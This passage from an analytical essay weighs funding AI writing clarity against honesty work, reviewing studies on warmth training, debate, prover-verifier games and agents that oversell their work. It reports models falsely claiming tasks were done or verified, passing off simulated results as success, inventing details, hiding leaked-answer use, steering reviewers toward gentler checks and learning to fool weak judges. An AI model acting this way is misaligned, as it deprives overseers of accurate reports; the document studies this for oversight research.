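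| Model | General knowledge (neutral / warm) | Misconceptions (neutral / warm) | Medicine (neutral / warm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 / −6 | −9 / −9 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −14 / −5 | −3 / −2 | −10 / −9 |

The neutral versions lost an average of 6.3 points over the nine comparisons and the warm versions lost 5.9, so warm training did no more damage overall than neutral training. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the single-question tests.

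This is good evidence that training on a narrow set of conversations can harm a small model whatever the tone. It does not overturn the earlier result, because the cold models in that study were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and did not get worse. Model size may explain the difference. The follow-up trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the cold models were much larger. Ibrahim and colleagues had already noticed that their smallest model was the easiest to damage.

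The question format may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues had models write their answers freely, but the follow-up tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which give a model little opportunity to soften an unwelcome truth.

In a second experiment, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Warm training now changed accuracy on the same three subjects by no more than 3 points in any model. But scores on the MASK honesty benchmark fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The warm models could still produce the right answers but gave them less reliably. The MASK test had only 125 questions, and its scores varied widely across the experiments, so the drop is only a hint and needs checking with a larger test.

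Another version learned to vary its tone with the subject. It was direct about mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, and warm only when someone needed emotional support. In all three models, this version scored higher on MASK than the uniformly warm one, though two of the three still scored lower than before training. The researchers also trained one model with a reward for empathy. It became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined, as the reading experiment would suggest for a reward that ignores the facts. They ran this experiment only once and call the result preliminary.

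Prioritizing accuracy can also affect tone. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where users sometimes deserved agreement and sometimes did not. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them also withheld deserved validation more often.

### Whether warmth can stand in for clarity

Developers tend to treat both warmth and clarity as matters of style that they can change without affecting what a model says. A company could easily produce training data for clarity as Ibrahim and colleagues did for warmth, by having a model rewrite old replies with instructions to keep the facts. The warmth study suggests that such instructions may not be enough to keep the trained model accurate, and that standard tests of knowledge may not detect the loss of accuracy. A model that learns to start from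 what the reader already believes may also learn to leave false beliefs uncorrected.

Warmth conflicts with honesty in a way that clarity does not. People soften bad news and tell white lies to be kind, so a model trained on human writing has often seen kindness and evasion together. People who want to avoid an unwelcome truth usually become vaguer. A clear statement that two tests fail is harder to mistake for good news than a vague one, and a clear false statement is easier to check.

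The cold models are closer than the warm models to what supporters of communication skill want. For the cold rewrites, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to deliver information "efficiently and clearly". Training on those rewrites did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. Supporters can reasonably cite this reassuring result as the closest thing to a trial of clarity training.

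It is still not a close match, because the instructions also asked for concise text without reassurance and did not ask for explanations, definitions or attention to what the reader already knew. Claude Fable 5's reports were also concise, and people could not follow them. Clarity may also have risks that neither tone would reveal. Simple explanations often leave out exceptions and doubts, so a model that imitates them might learn to sound surer than it should.

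To test this directly, researchers could take the same 1,617 conversations, have a model rewrite the replies for a reader new to the subject, and train one version on those rewrites and another on rewrites that change the wording but not the clarity. Both versions would then answer open questions, including some where the user is wrong or the honest answer is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues trained most of their models on two graphics processors, so the test would cost little compared with any programme to make models articulate. If the clearer version made more errors or dropped more caveats, a funder would find out before paying for a larger programme.

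## Debate and checkable solutions as aids to human judges

In the experiments on persuasion and on pleasing readers, one model addressed one reader, and nobody argued back. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, making models better at arguing could help people find the truth, and the tendency of articulate models to be more persuasive would be a weaker reason not to invest in communication skill.

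### Two debaters and a story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with hard questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story, and each argued for a different answer. The judge saw the question, the answers and the arguments, but not the story.

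The debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after reading what the other had written in earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified otherwise. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. A model in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues could gain reward by inventing evidence, but here judges would see an invented quotation marked as unverified.

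For comparison, the researchers also tried *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for one answer and took questions from the judge. The model had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. It could write 300 words a round, to match the total length of two debaters' arguments.

Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser, and 60% with no help. AI judges did worse in the same three conditions, at 76%, 54% and 48%. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on the hard questions, though they would probably have scored higher on the clearer ones that Khan and colleagues selected.

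Khan and colleagues also examined the cases that human judges got wrong. After a debate, judges usually erred because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. With a single adviser, they usually erred because they had failed to draw out the important quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer. A judge who has not read the story does not know what to ask for. The manager of the agent that sped up the invoice program has the same problem if the report leaves out the failing tests, but an opponent would have a reason to mention them. In the study, letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

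### More persuasive debaters and advisers

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive without rewarding truth. A model wrote several drafts of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to convince a judge. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected political messages in much the same way, the open models' claims became slightly less accurate.

Twenty versions of the debaters competed in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers gave each version one rating for its performance when it defended the right answer, $E^C$, and another for when it defended the wrong one, $E^I$. As in chess ratings, the gap between two opponents gives the chance of winning:

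$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}.$$

If the ratings are equal, the judge picks the right answer half the time. A lead of 100 points for the right answer raises this to 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

In debates, models argued more persuasively for right answers than for wrong ones, and this gap grew as they became more persuasive overall, so the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. When the judge heard from a single adviser instead, the same method improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models already argued well for the truth because of their earlier training, so selecting for persuasion mostly helped them find deceptive ways to defend falsehoods.

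This is the best evidence that skill at persuasion can help people find the truth, but it has two important limits. The judges in the tournament were AI models, so the result does not show that human judges also become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. The debaters had also been trained in a way that tends to make models honest, and Khan and colleagues do not know whether debate would work with models that try to deceive.

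Earlier trials suggest that human judges also need skilled debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that human judges gained little from debates of one or two turns in 2022. A 2023 study found that debate helped when capable people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

### Longer explanations without an opponent

An ordinary report from an AI system is more like the single adviser than a debate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation alone. The 301 participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

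One measure in the study is how often readers had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and readers of the models' normal explanations scored about 60%. The researchers also calculated the models' own confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, and this scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

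The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version used about nine words to give only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers became more confident as the explanations grew longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest version, a difference that could easily be chance.

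Matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. An explanation would begin "I am not sure", for example, when the model was unsure. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which wording and confidence matched.

This result supports critics who would rather spend the money on truthfulness, since a brief, honest statement of confidence achieved what a hundred words of explanation did not. But longer explanations are not necessarily clearer, and a well-trained writer might explain more in 34 words than these older models did in 115.

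### Later trials with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people already had firm opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims about the disease. The AI debaters and advisers could cite reference sources.

The single adviser strongly influenced judges, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When judges started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% ended up right. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, about half gave it up. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed. Debate raised accuracy by seven points. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15 points among judges with mainstream views. Among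 sceptics, the advantage was under five points, which could be chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text to draw on. People judged statements about unfamiliar technologies, and roughly half of them started with a false belief about the subject. The table gives human judges' percentage accuracy in the three studies. The starting figure for Khan and colleagues comes from judges who had no help, while the other two studies asked the same people before and after they had help.

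| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Khan and colleagues (stories, verified quotations) | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19, cited sources) | 61 → 60 | 63 → 70 |
| Carro and colleagues (new technologies, no hidden text) | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |

Debate did better each time. But people's final accuracy was highest when a program had verified the quotations, and only slightly better than chance when the debaters had no special source of evidence. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that the evidence caused this gap, though Khan and colleagues expected it to matter. They warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another story and the judge could not tell.

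The gain in the newest study also calls for some caution because the debate group started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are unsure and guess again will drift back towards 50%. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate and giving more weight to confident judges worked better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. A group discussion after the debate added nothing.

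### Whether debate is better than trusting the model

In all three studies, the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Real assistants choose their own answers and are usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

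Before questioning the model, half the participants read arguments it had written for both answers. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants overall scored lower than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, but they also trusted it less, so they rejected some of its correct answers. In a second study, people who looked for evidence online became more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong.

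The same comparison makes Khan and colleagues' result less impressive. GPT-4-Turbo chose correctly about 92% of the time when it could read the story, so a person who accepted its honest choice would have done better than the human judges, who were right 88% of the time after a debate.

Supporters of debate can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure for oversight. If 950 of an agent's 1,000 reports are sound and 50 hide a serious fault, a manager who accepts them all is right 95% of the time but catches no faults. A manager who uses debate might wrongly question 10% of the sound reports and catch 60% of the faulty ones. That manager would be right only 88.5% of the time, but would stop 30 faulty reports while making 95 unnecessary checks. If a check takes ten minutes and a fault leads to thousands of wrong invoices, the less accurate manager does the better job. The improvement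 that Recchia and colleagues found when the model was wrong is therefore encouraging, though it came from an analysis they had not planned.

### Solutions that a small checker can follow

Debate adds an opponent while the judge is deciding. Another approach trains the model with an opponent so that its solutions are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used this approach on school mathematics problems.

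The *prover* is a large model that writes solutions, and the *verifier* is a much smaller model that judges them. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised writing solutions that the verifier would accept. Its instructions assigned it either a helpful role, in which the solutions had to be correct, or a sneaky role, in which they had to be incorrect. The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

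Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward in the helpful role was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V' > 0 \\ -V' & \text{if the solution is wrong and } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a wrong solution that scores above average receives a larger penalty the more convincing it is. The sneaky role reverses the signs in the first two lines.

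To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They also tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model. When a verifier helped train the prover, contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the starting model's solutions, which were easy to follow but more often wrong.

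That is a good result for supporters of articulacy, because nobody had to define good writing or ask people to rate it. It is also a little surprising, since Shu and colleagues found that a language model was a poor substitute for human readers during training. In simple arithmetic, a small model and a hurried person may have trouble with the same things.

Training became unstable when the verifier was very small, and training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that people found hard to judge. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

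Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that depended only on the verifier's score, regardless of whether the answer was right. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy fell below 20% as it learned what the verifier would accept. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed the collapse, and with larger verifiers the collapse eventually stopped occurring within the training run. But in a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, people became no better at judging the solutions.

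As training with the full method went on, the sneaky solutions contained subtler mistakes, and people in another pilot study became worse at spotting them. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so a company that released the helpful one might also be releasing a model skilled at deception.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

A model trained to write checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained solely to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

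If making a model's solutions easier to check unavoidably makes it less accurate, customers who want correct answers may not buy it, even if its mistakes are easier to find. This is a better argument for spending safety money on communication skill than the complaints about Claude Fable 5's reports, because Anthropic could address those without obviously making the model less capable.

However, Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions checkable, because their model used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee instead trained one model to solve problems and a second, the *translator*, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained by roughly the older method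 reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee thought the rewritten solutions looked shorter and better organised, but did not test them on people. They also checked only whether the translator kept the solver's final answer. That may be enough in mathematics, where any valid proof is as good as the original, but a manager reading a report on an agent's work needs to know what the agent did. A translator that kept only the conclusion could describe tests that the agent never ran.

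### Training models through debate

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate during training. One model practised as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether the solver's answer was right. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model without a critic.

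Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

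This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

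AI judges are less dependable than these results alone suggest. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

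### What an articulacy programme would have to add

Skilled argument helped people most when an opponent could expose what the other side left out and a program could verify the evidence. In training, it helped when the judge or checker faced deliberate attempts to fool it, and when the model lost reward for convincing mistakes. Training a model only to write reports that readers find clear would include none of these safeguards and would leave the judge with a single adviser. Selecting single advisers for persuasiveness made judges less accurate, and scoring clarity by readers' reactions could do the same.

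Developers could add the missing parts by having software attach the test results to the invoice agent's report, so that the manager would not depend on the agent's description of them. A second agent with access to the full record could then point out, in up to a hundred words, anything important that the report omitted. Using a second agent would cost more than training for clarity, because it would have to review the work each time. It would also be harder to train than a mathematics prover, because no answer key lists everything that a report on a week's work should mention. None of these experiments tested such reports.

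Communication skill would still be useful in such a system. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates usually went wrong because the honest side argued badly, and Kenton and colleagues' critic had to fit a difficult objection into 150 words. Better explainers could help with both problems. A funder concerned with safety should therefore pay for the opponent and the verified evidence first, and then for clearer writing where judges still reject true arguments because they cannot follow them.

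## Agents that oversell their work

An agent *oversells* its work when it presents the work as more complete, correct or successful than it is, for example by skipping part of a job and then reporting that it has finished. Clearer prose would not make that report true. The case for spending safety money on communication skill therefore depends partly on how often agents oversell their work and how often they merely describe it badly.

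### Greenblatt's account

The most detailed account of overselling is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research. The articulacy post refers readers to the essay for the truthfulness problems that the post sets aside.

Greenblatt had mostly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they oversold their work, downplayed or omitted problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they often cheated and did not make this clear afterwards. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct lie that was obviously intentional, but he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest".

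The faults appeared mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary programming, and on tasks whose results a program could not easily check. Cheating was more common when a shortcut was similar to something the model had good reason to do and the instructions did not explicitly forbid it. For example, a model building a software attack to test a system's defences may sensibly simulate some parts while it works on others. Greenblatt found that models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a full success. On some kinds of task, he saw cheating well over half the time.

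In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually done the restructuring, it said it had not.

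Another agent ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages, and reported only that the job was done. It too admitted the failure when he asked. Both models could describe plainly what had gone wrong, so a lack of skill with words does not explain why they left it out.

Greenblatt mainly blames training in which the grader cannot easily tell good work from work that only looks good. He thinks models have learned a general tendency towards "apparent-success-seeking", which consists mostly of habits and motivated reasoning rather than deliberate plans to deceive.

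His evidence is one expert's experience, with few counts and no random sample. He says his use is unusual, because he often leaves agents to work alone for a long time on tasks near the limit of their ability. Some of the failures may come from a lack of skill. But other users describe similar behaviour on more ordinary work. In the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one programmer writes that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks something and then claims the test was already failing, almost always without having checked.

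### Reviews by other AI systems

An obvious remedy is to have a second AI system review the work. Greenblatt found that this gives a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases if he tells the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions of the work. On harder projects, he ran into several problems. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a gentler review. Reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and occasionally a write-up persuaded them even then. Projects in which agents cheated could also look better to a reviewer than projects with more real progress.

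Agents also made excuses to reviewers, describing missing work as future work or blaming time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt eventually set up his software so that an agent could stop only after writing a sentence confirming that it had completed the task and a long checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was untrue. With measures tailored to each problem, he resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another.

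These failures weaken the argument that articulate AI systems would help with scalable oversight by explaining other systems' behaviour to people. An explainer that believes another agent's inflated write-up will pass the error on, however well it writes. In one of Greenblatt's projects, several agents had separately tried to raise a score, and he asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach blatantly cheated. The model did not point this out until he asked, although it then said so immediately, and he wasted time refining the result.

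This case partly supports investing in communication skill. The model's summary contained enough detail for a close reader to discover the cheating, but a good writer would have put that information first. Models often oversell their work this way, by mentioning a serious failure somewhere in a list of limitations. Training them to start with what matters most to the reader might help.

### How worrying the behaviour is

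The main disagreement in the replies was about how alarming this behaviour is. One commenter, Sam, accepts that it exists and now thinks it more common than before reading the essay. But Sam finds it less frightening than faults many people had expected in models this capable, such as secretly working to undermine their own training or pursuing harmful goals across many situations. Sam adds that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agrees with much of this but is less reassured, because he would have put the chance of scheming in such models at only about 2%.

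Another commenter questions whether models admit their mistakes, and cites a case Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview. The model had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said checking would delay the work. A reply points out that Anthropic's examples came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one.

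As long as models admit failures when asked, a supervisor can get much of the missing information by asking, "Did you complete everything I asked for?" That costs far less than training models to communicate better. If models begin to answer such questions falsely, the supervisor will need evidence that clear writing can't provide.

### What developers have measured since

For its June system card, Anthropic had Claude search for clear faults in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, the model it also released as Fable 5. Three of the groups of faults concern truthfulness.

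| Fault | Number of uses | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one of the 16 cases, a user asked the model to rebuild a workflow that produced a revenue report. The model checked the code without running it, then told the user it had "verified end-to-end" that the workflow was sound. The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it.

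In a case from the last group, the model reported a security fault that could let one customer's requests use another customer's credentials, and it called the program's choice of credentials "indeterminate". When the user asked for proof, the model found that it had opened a test session and done nothing in it. It admitted that "indeterminate" implied it had observed unpredictable behaviour, "when the truth is *we never looked*". Both false claims were easy to understand.

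The table probably undercounts false reports. The search covered only faults that were unmistakable or would embarrass a competent employee, and the reviewer was an AI system of the kind that Greenblatt found too trusting. In Anthropic's detailed examples of false reports, a program failure, an incident or the user's suspicion exposed the error. A false report that nobody challenged would have been harder for the reviewer to find.

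Unclear reports seem to be more common than false ones. Jiang and colleagues judged 54% of agents' replies unusable, while Anthropic found false claims in a few per cent of uses. But the two figures measure different things, since Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as unusable if it left even one question unanswered.

Frequency also matters less than what the reader does next. A manager who cannot understand "RF pair off per N3" knows that something is missing and can ask about it. But if the manager reads that the invoice program passes all sixty tests, they have no reason to ask, so they send out the faulty invoices. Untruthful reports are therefore the more serious failing for oversight, even if unclear ones waste more of people's time.

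Other tests in the same system card support the view that the two failings are separate. In one, Anthropic's researchers let models come across leaked answers while solving problems on the company's internal systems. Even when instructed to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the cases where it had seen one. Claude models nearly always admitted it when asked in a follow-up message. When the instructions called the use of leaked answers "cheating", every model became less likely to mention using them. The label apparently made the models less willing to disclose, since it does not affect their writing ability.

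Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some cases, the model stopped work early and internally attributed this to fatigue or worry about running out of space for text, but did not tell the user either reason. The tool can produce false descriptions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

There is also evidence of rapid improvement. To test honesty, the researchers showed a model the record of a coding job with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked it to summarise the work. They chose jobs in which an earlier model had misled the user. Some requests were neutral, and others began by praising the work. The software company Digital Applied (2026) reports that 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The jobs were shorter than those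 where such failures usually occur, and the model was summarising work it had not done itself, so the rate on a real week-long project could be much higher.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 again made fewer false claims of completion, but the trend is not the same at every company. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's own list of the model's misbehaviour included making up research results. OpenAI attributed the misbehaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and advised users to supervise long coding jobs. Transformer is sceptical of this safeguard because many users know too little about programming to supervise the work.

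These results broadly fit Greenblatt's forecast. In April he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would greatly decrease within a year on tasks about as hard for the new models as the earlier tasks were for the old ones, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expected it to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge, and he thinks commercial pressure will mainly fix faults that customers can notice. The objection that a problem will soon solve itself therefore applies to some overselling as well as to bad prose. A funder who values truthfulness over articulate writing should still concentrate on work that customers cannot check.

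### The objection to a rubric for clear writing

One commenter on the articulacy post warned that clear falsehoods can pass a test of clarity. The commenter thinks such a test would fail in the cases that matter most, where what the user will accept differs from what is true. In those cases, a grader who likes good news will favour a welcome falsehood over an unwelcome truth. The commenter concludes that training for articulacy would smooth outputs that should "stay rough".

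The conclusion is weaker than the argument before it. Rough prose would be a useful warning if untruthful reports were usually rougher than truthful ones, but nobody has shown this. The false claim about the revenue workflow was smoothly written. Much of Claude Fable 5's baffling prose described real work, so a manager who distrusted every badly written report would reject many accurate ones.

The rest of the objection is sound if the grader sees only the report. A rubric based on the reader's questions, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, would at least penalise omissions. If the manager needs to know whether the tests passed, a report that does not mention them fails. But the model can satisfy this rubric by answering "yes" whether or not the tests passed.

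Supporters can reply that a second grader should check each report against a record of the commands the agent ran, the error messages it received and the results of its tests. This grader could calculate two scores:

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{claims that the record confirms}}{\text{checkable claims in the report}}$$

$$\text{disclosure} = \frac{\text{serious problems that the report mentions}}{\text{serious problems in the record}}$$

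Suppose the invoice agent reports only that the program now takes twelve minutes instead of forty. The claim matches the record, so support is 1, but disclosure is 0 because the report leaves out both failing tests. If the agent falsely adds that all sixty tests pass, support falls to one half. A report that gives the new running time and both failures scores 1 on each measure. Anthropic's test of honest summaries measures something close to disclosure, so developers can already measure this on a small scale.

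A developer who trained on these scores would have to guard against agents that avoid creating evidence of failure. Greenblatt found models reluctant to test a whole program from start to finish, and guesses that failed tests had lowered their reward in training. An agent that runs no tests has no failures to disclose, so the list of serious problems should include any required check that the agent skipped. Ordinary software should compile as much of the list as possible, and an AI grader should complete it before reading the agent's report, so that a persuasive report cannot influence the list. The list should also depend more on what the agent did than on its written reasoning, because Anthropic found Fable 5.1's underlying model unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

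Even a complete record does not show how much a problem matters. In one of Anthropic's tests, an existing script counted two people of unknown age as zero years old, which lowered the average. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", although it mentioned that they skewed the results. Both reports disclosed the problem, but a hurried reader would be more likely to act on Opus 4.8's.

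The opposite fault is to make something trivial sound important. In the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, someone who runs a software security company describes models that report a trivial flaw when they can't find a real one. For example, a model may warn that a web page loads code from Google Analytics and that anyone who took over that service could reach the customers. The warning is accurate and easy to understand, but it presents a fruitless search as a discovery. Grading such reports requires someone who knows the subject.

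Some work also leaves no record that could show whether its conclusions are right. Another commenter suggests waiting, because a strategy memo that nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed. The commenter concedes that waiting would not help with questions on which experts may still disagree years later, such as whether a plan for safety research is any good. Neither a clarity rubric nor a record would protect readers from overselling on those questions.

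### Whether clearer writing makes dishonesty easier to detect

One of the articulacy post's three claims is that a misleading report becomes a better sign of untruthfulness once models write well. An example with invented numbers shows when this would help.

Suppose agents write 1,000 reports. Of these, 100 are truthful but so badly written that readers misunderstand them, and another 20 are false. For simplicity, the example treats every false report as dishonest, although some would be honest mistakes. Readers notice problems in all 100 confusing reports and in 10 of the false ones, so 10 of the 110 failures they notice, or 9%, are dishonest.

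If training reduces the confusing reports to 10 and changes nothing else, readers notice 20 failures, half of them dishonest. As the post claims, a supervisor who sees a misleading report then has much better reason to suspect the model.

But training could also make false reports smoother, so that readers notice only 4 of them. The dishonest share of noticed failures is then 4 of 14, or 29%. That is still three times the original share, even though unnoticed false reports have risen from 10 to 16. Training could instead make false claims more specific and easier to check, as "verified end-to-end" was for the user who ran the workflow. The last row of the table covers this case, with an assumed 15 false reports noticed.

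| | Confusing reports | False reports noticed | Dishonest share of noticed failures | False reports unnoticed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 100 | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| Clearer prose, falsehoods as easy to notice | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Clearer prose, falsehoods harder to notice | 10 | 4 | 29% | 16 |
| Clearer prose, falsehoods easier to notice | 10 | 15 | 60% | 5 |

If $B$ is the number of confusing reports, $F$ the number of false ones and $d$ the fraction of false ones that readers notice, then

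$$\text{dishonest share} = \frac{dF}{B + dF}, \qquad \text{unnoticed} = (1-d)F.$$

The second formula does not contain $B$, so removing bad prose does not by itself reduce the number of false reports that people believe. That number, weighted by the harm each report could do, matters most for safety, because people act on the reports they believe. The dishonest share can rise while this weighted number increases, so the share would be a poor measure of a programme's success.

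The share still has some value when supervisors have little time. Suppose a supervisor can investigate only 20 failures. Before the training, 20 picked at random from the 110 would include about two dishonest reports. In the third row of the table, the supervisor could investigate all 14 failures and would find four dishonest reports. The training would make it easier to discover that a model is dishonest, even though more of its false reports got through. A supervisor with time to investigate more than 44 of the original 110 would have found more than four without the training. So the claim is most useful to an understaffed safety team that wants to know whether a model can be trusted, and least useful to a manager who has to decide today whether to send the invoices.

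Nobody seems to know which row is closest to the truth. Developers could estimate how many reports are false by having people compare a random sample of them with the full record. Counting users' complaints would not be enough, because it would miss the falsehoods that nobody noticed.

They would also need to know how often people notice false reports before and after agents are trained to write clearly. Researchers could take agents' work with known faults, prepare false reports on it in the old style and the clearer one, and mix them with truthful reports. Readers would have their usual amount of time and would not know which reports were false. About 40 false reports in each style would be enough to reliably show a fall in detection from 50% to 20%, as in the third row, if a different reader judged each one. The trial would cost far less than a training programme, and a funder could ask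 for it first.

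## Honesty training and outside review as rival uses of the effort

Money spent on making agents' reports clearer can't be spent on making them true or on paying outsiders to check them. The project's *opportunity cost* is what that money would otherwise have achieved, and it could be reason enough not to invest even if every objection listed in *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* failed and articulacy training made AI somewhat safer.

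### When articulacy work displaces other safety work

How much an articulacy project displaces depends on who pays for it. Let $A$ be its benefit to safety, $C$ the benefit of the best safety project that the same resources could have supported, and $s$ the share of those resources that would otherwise have gone to safety. If the rest would have done nothing for safety, the articulacy project is worthwhile when

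$$A > sC.$$

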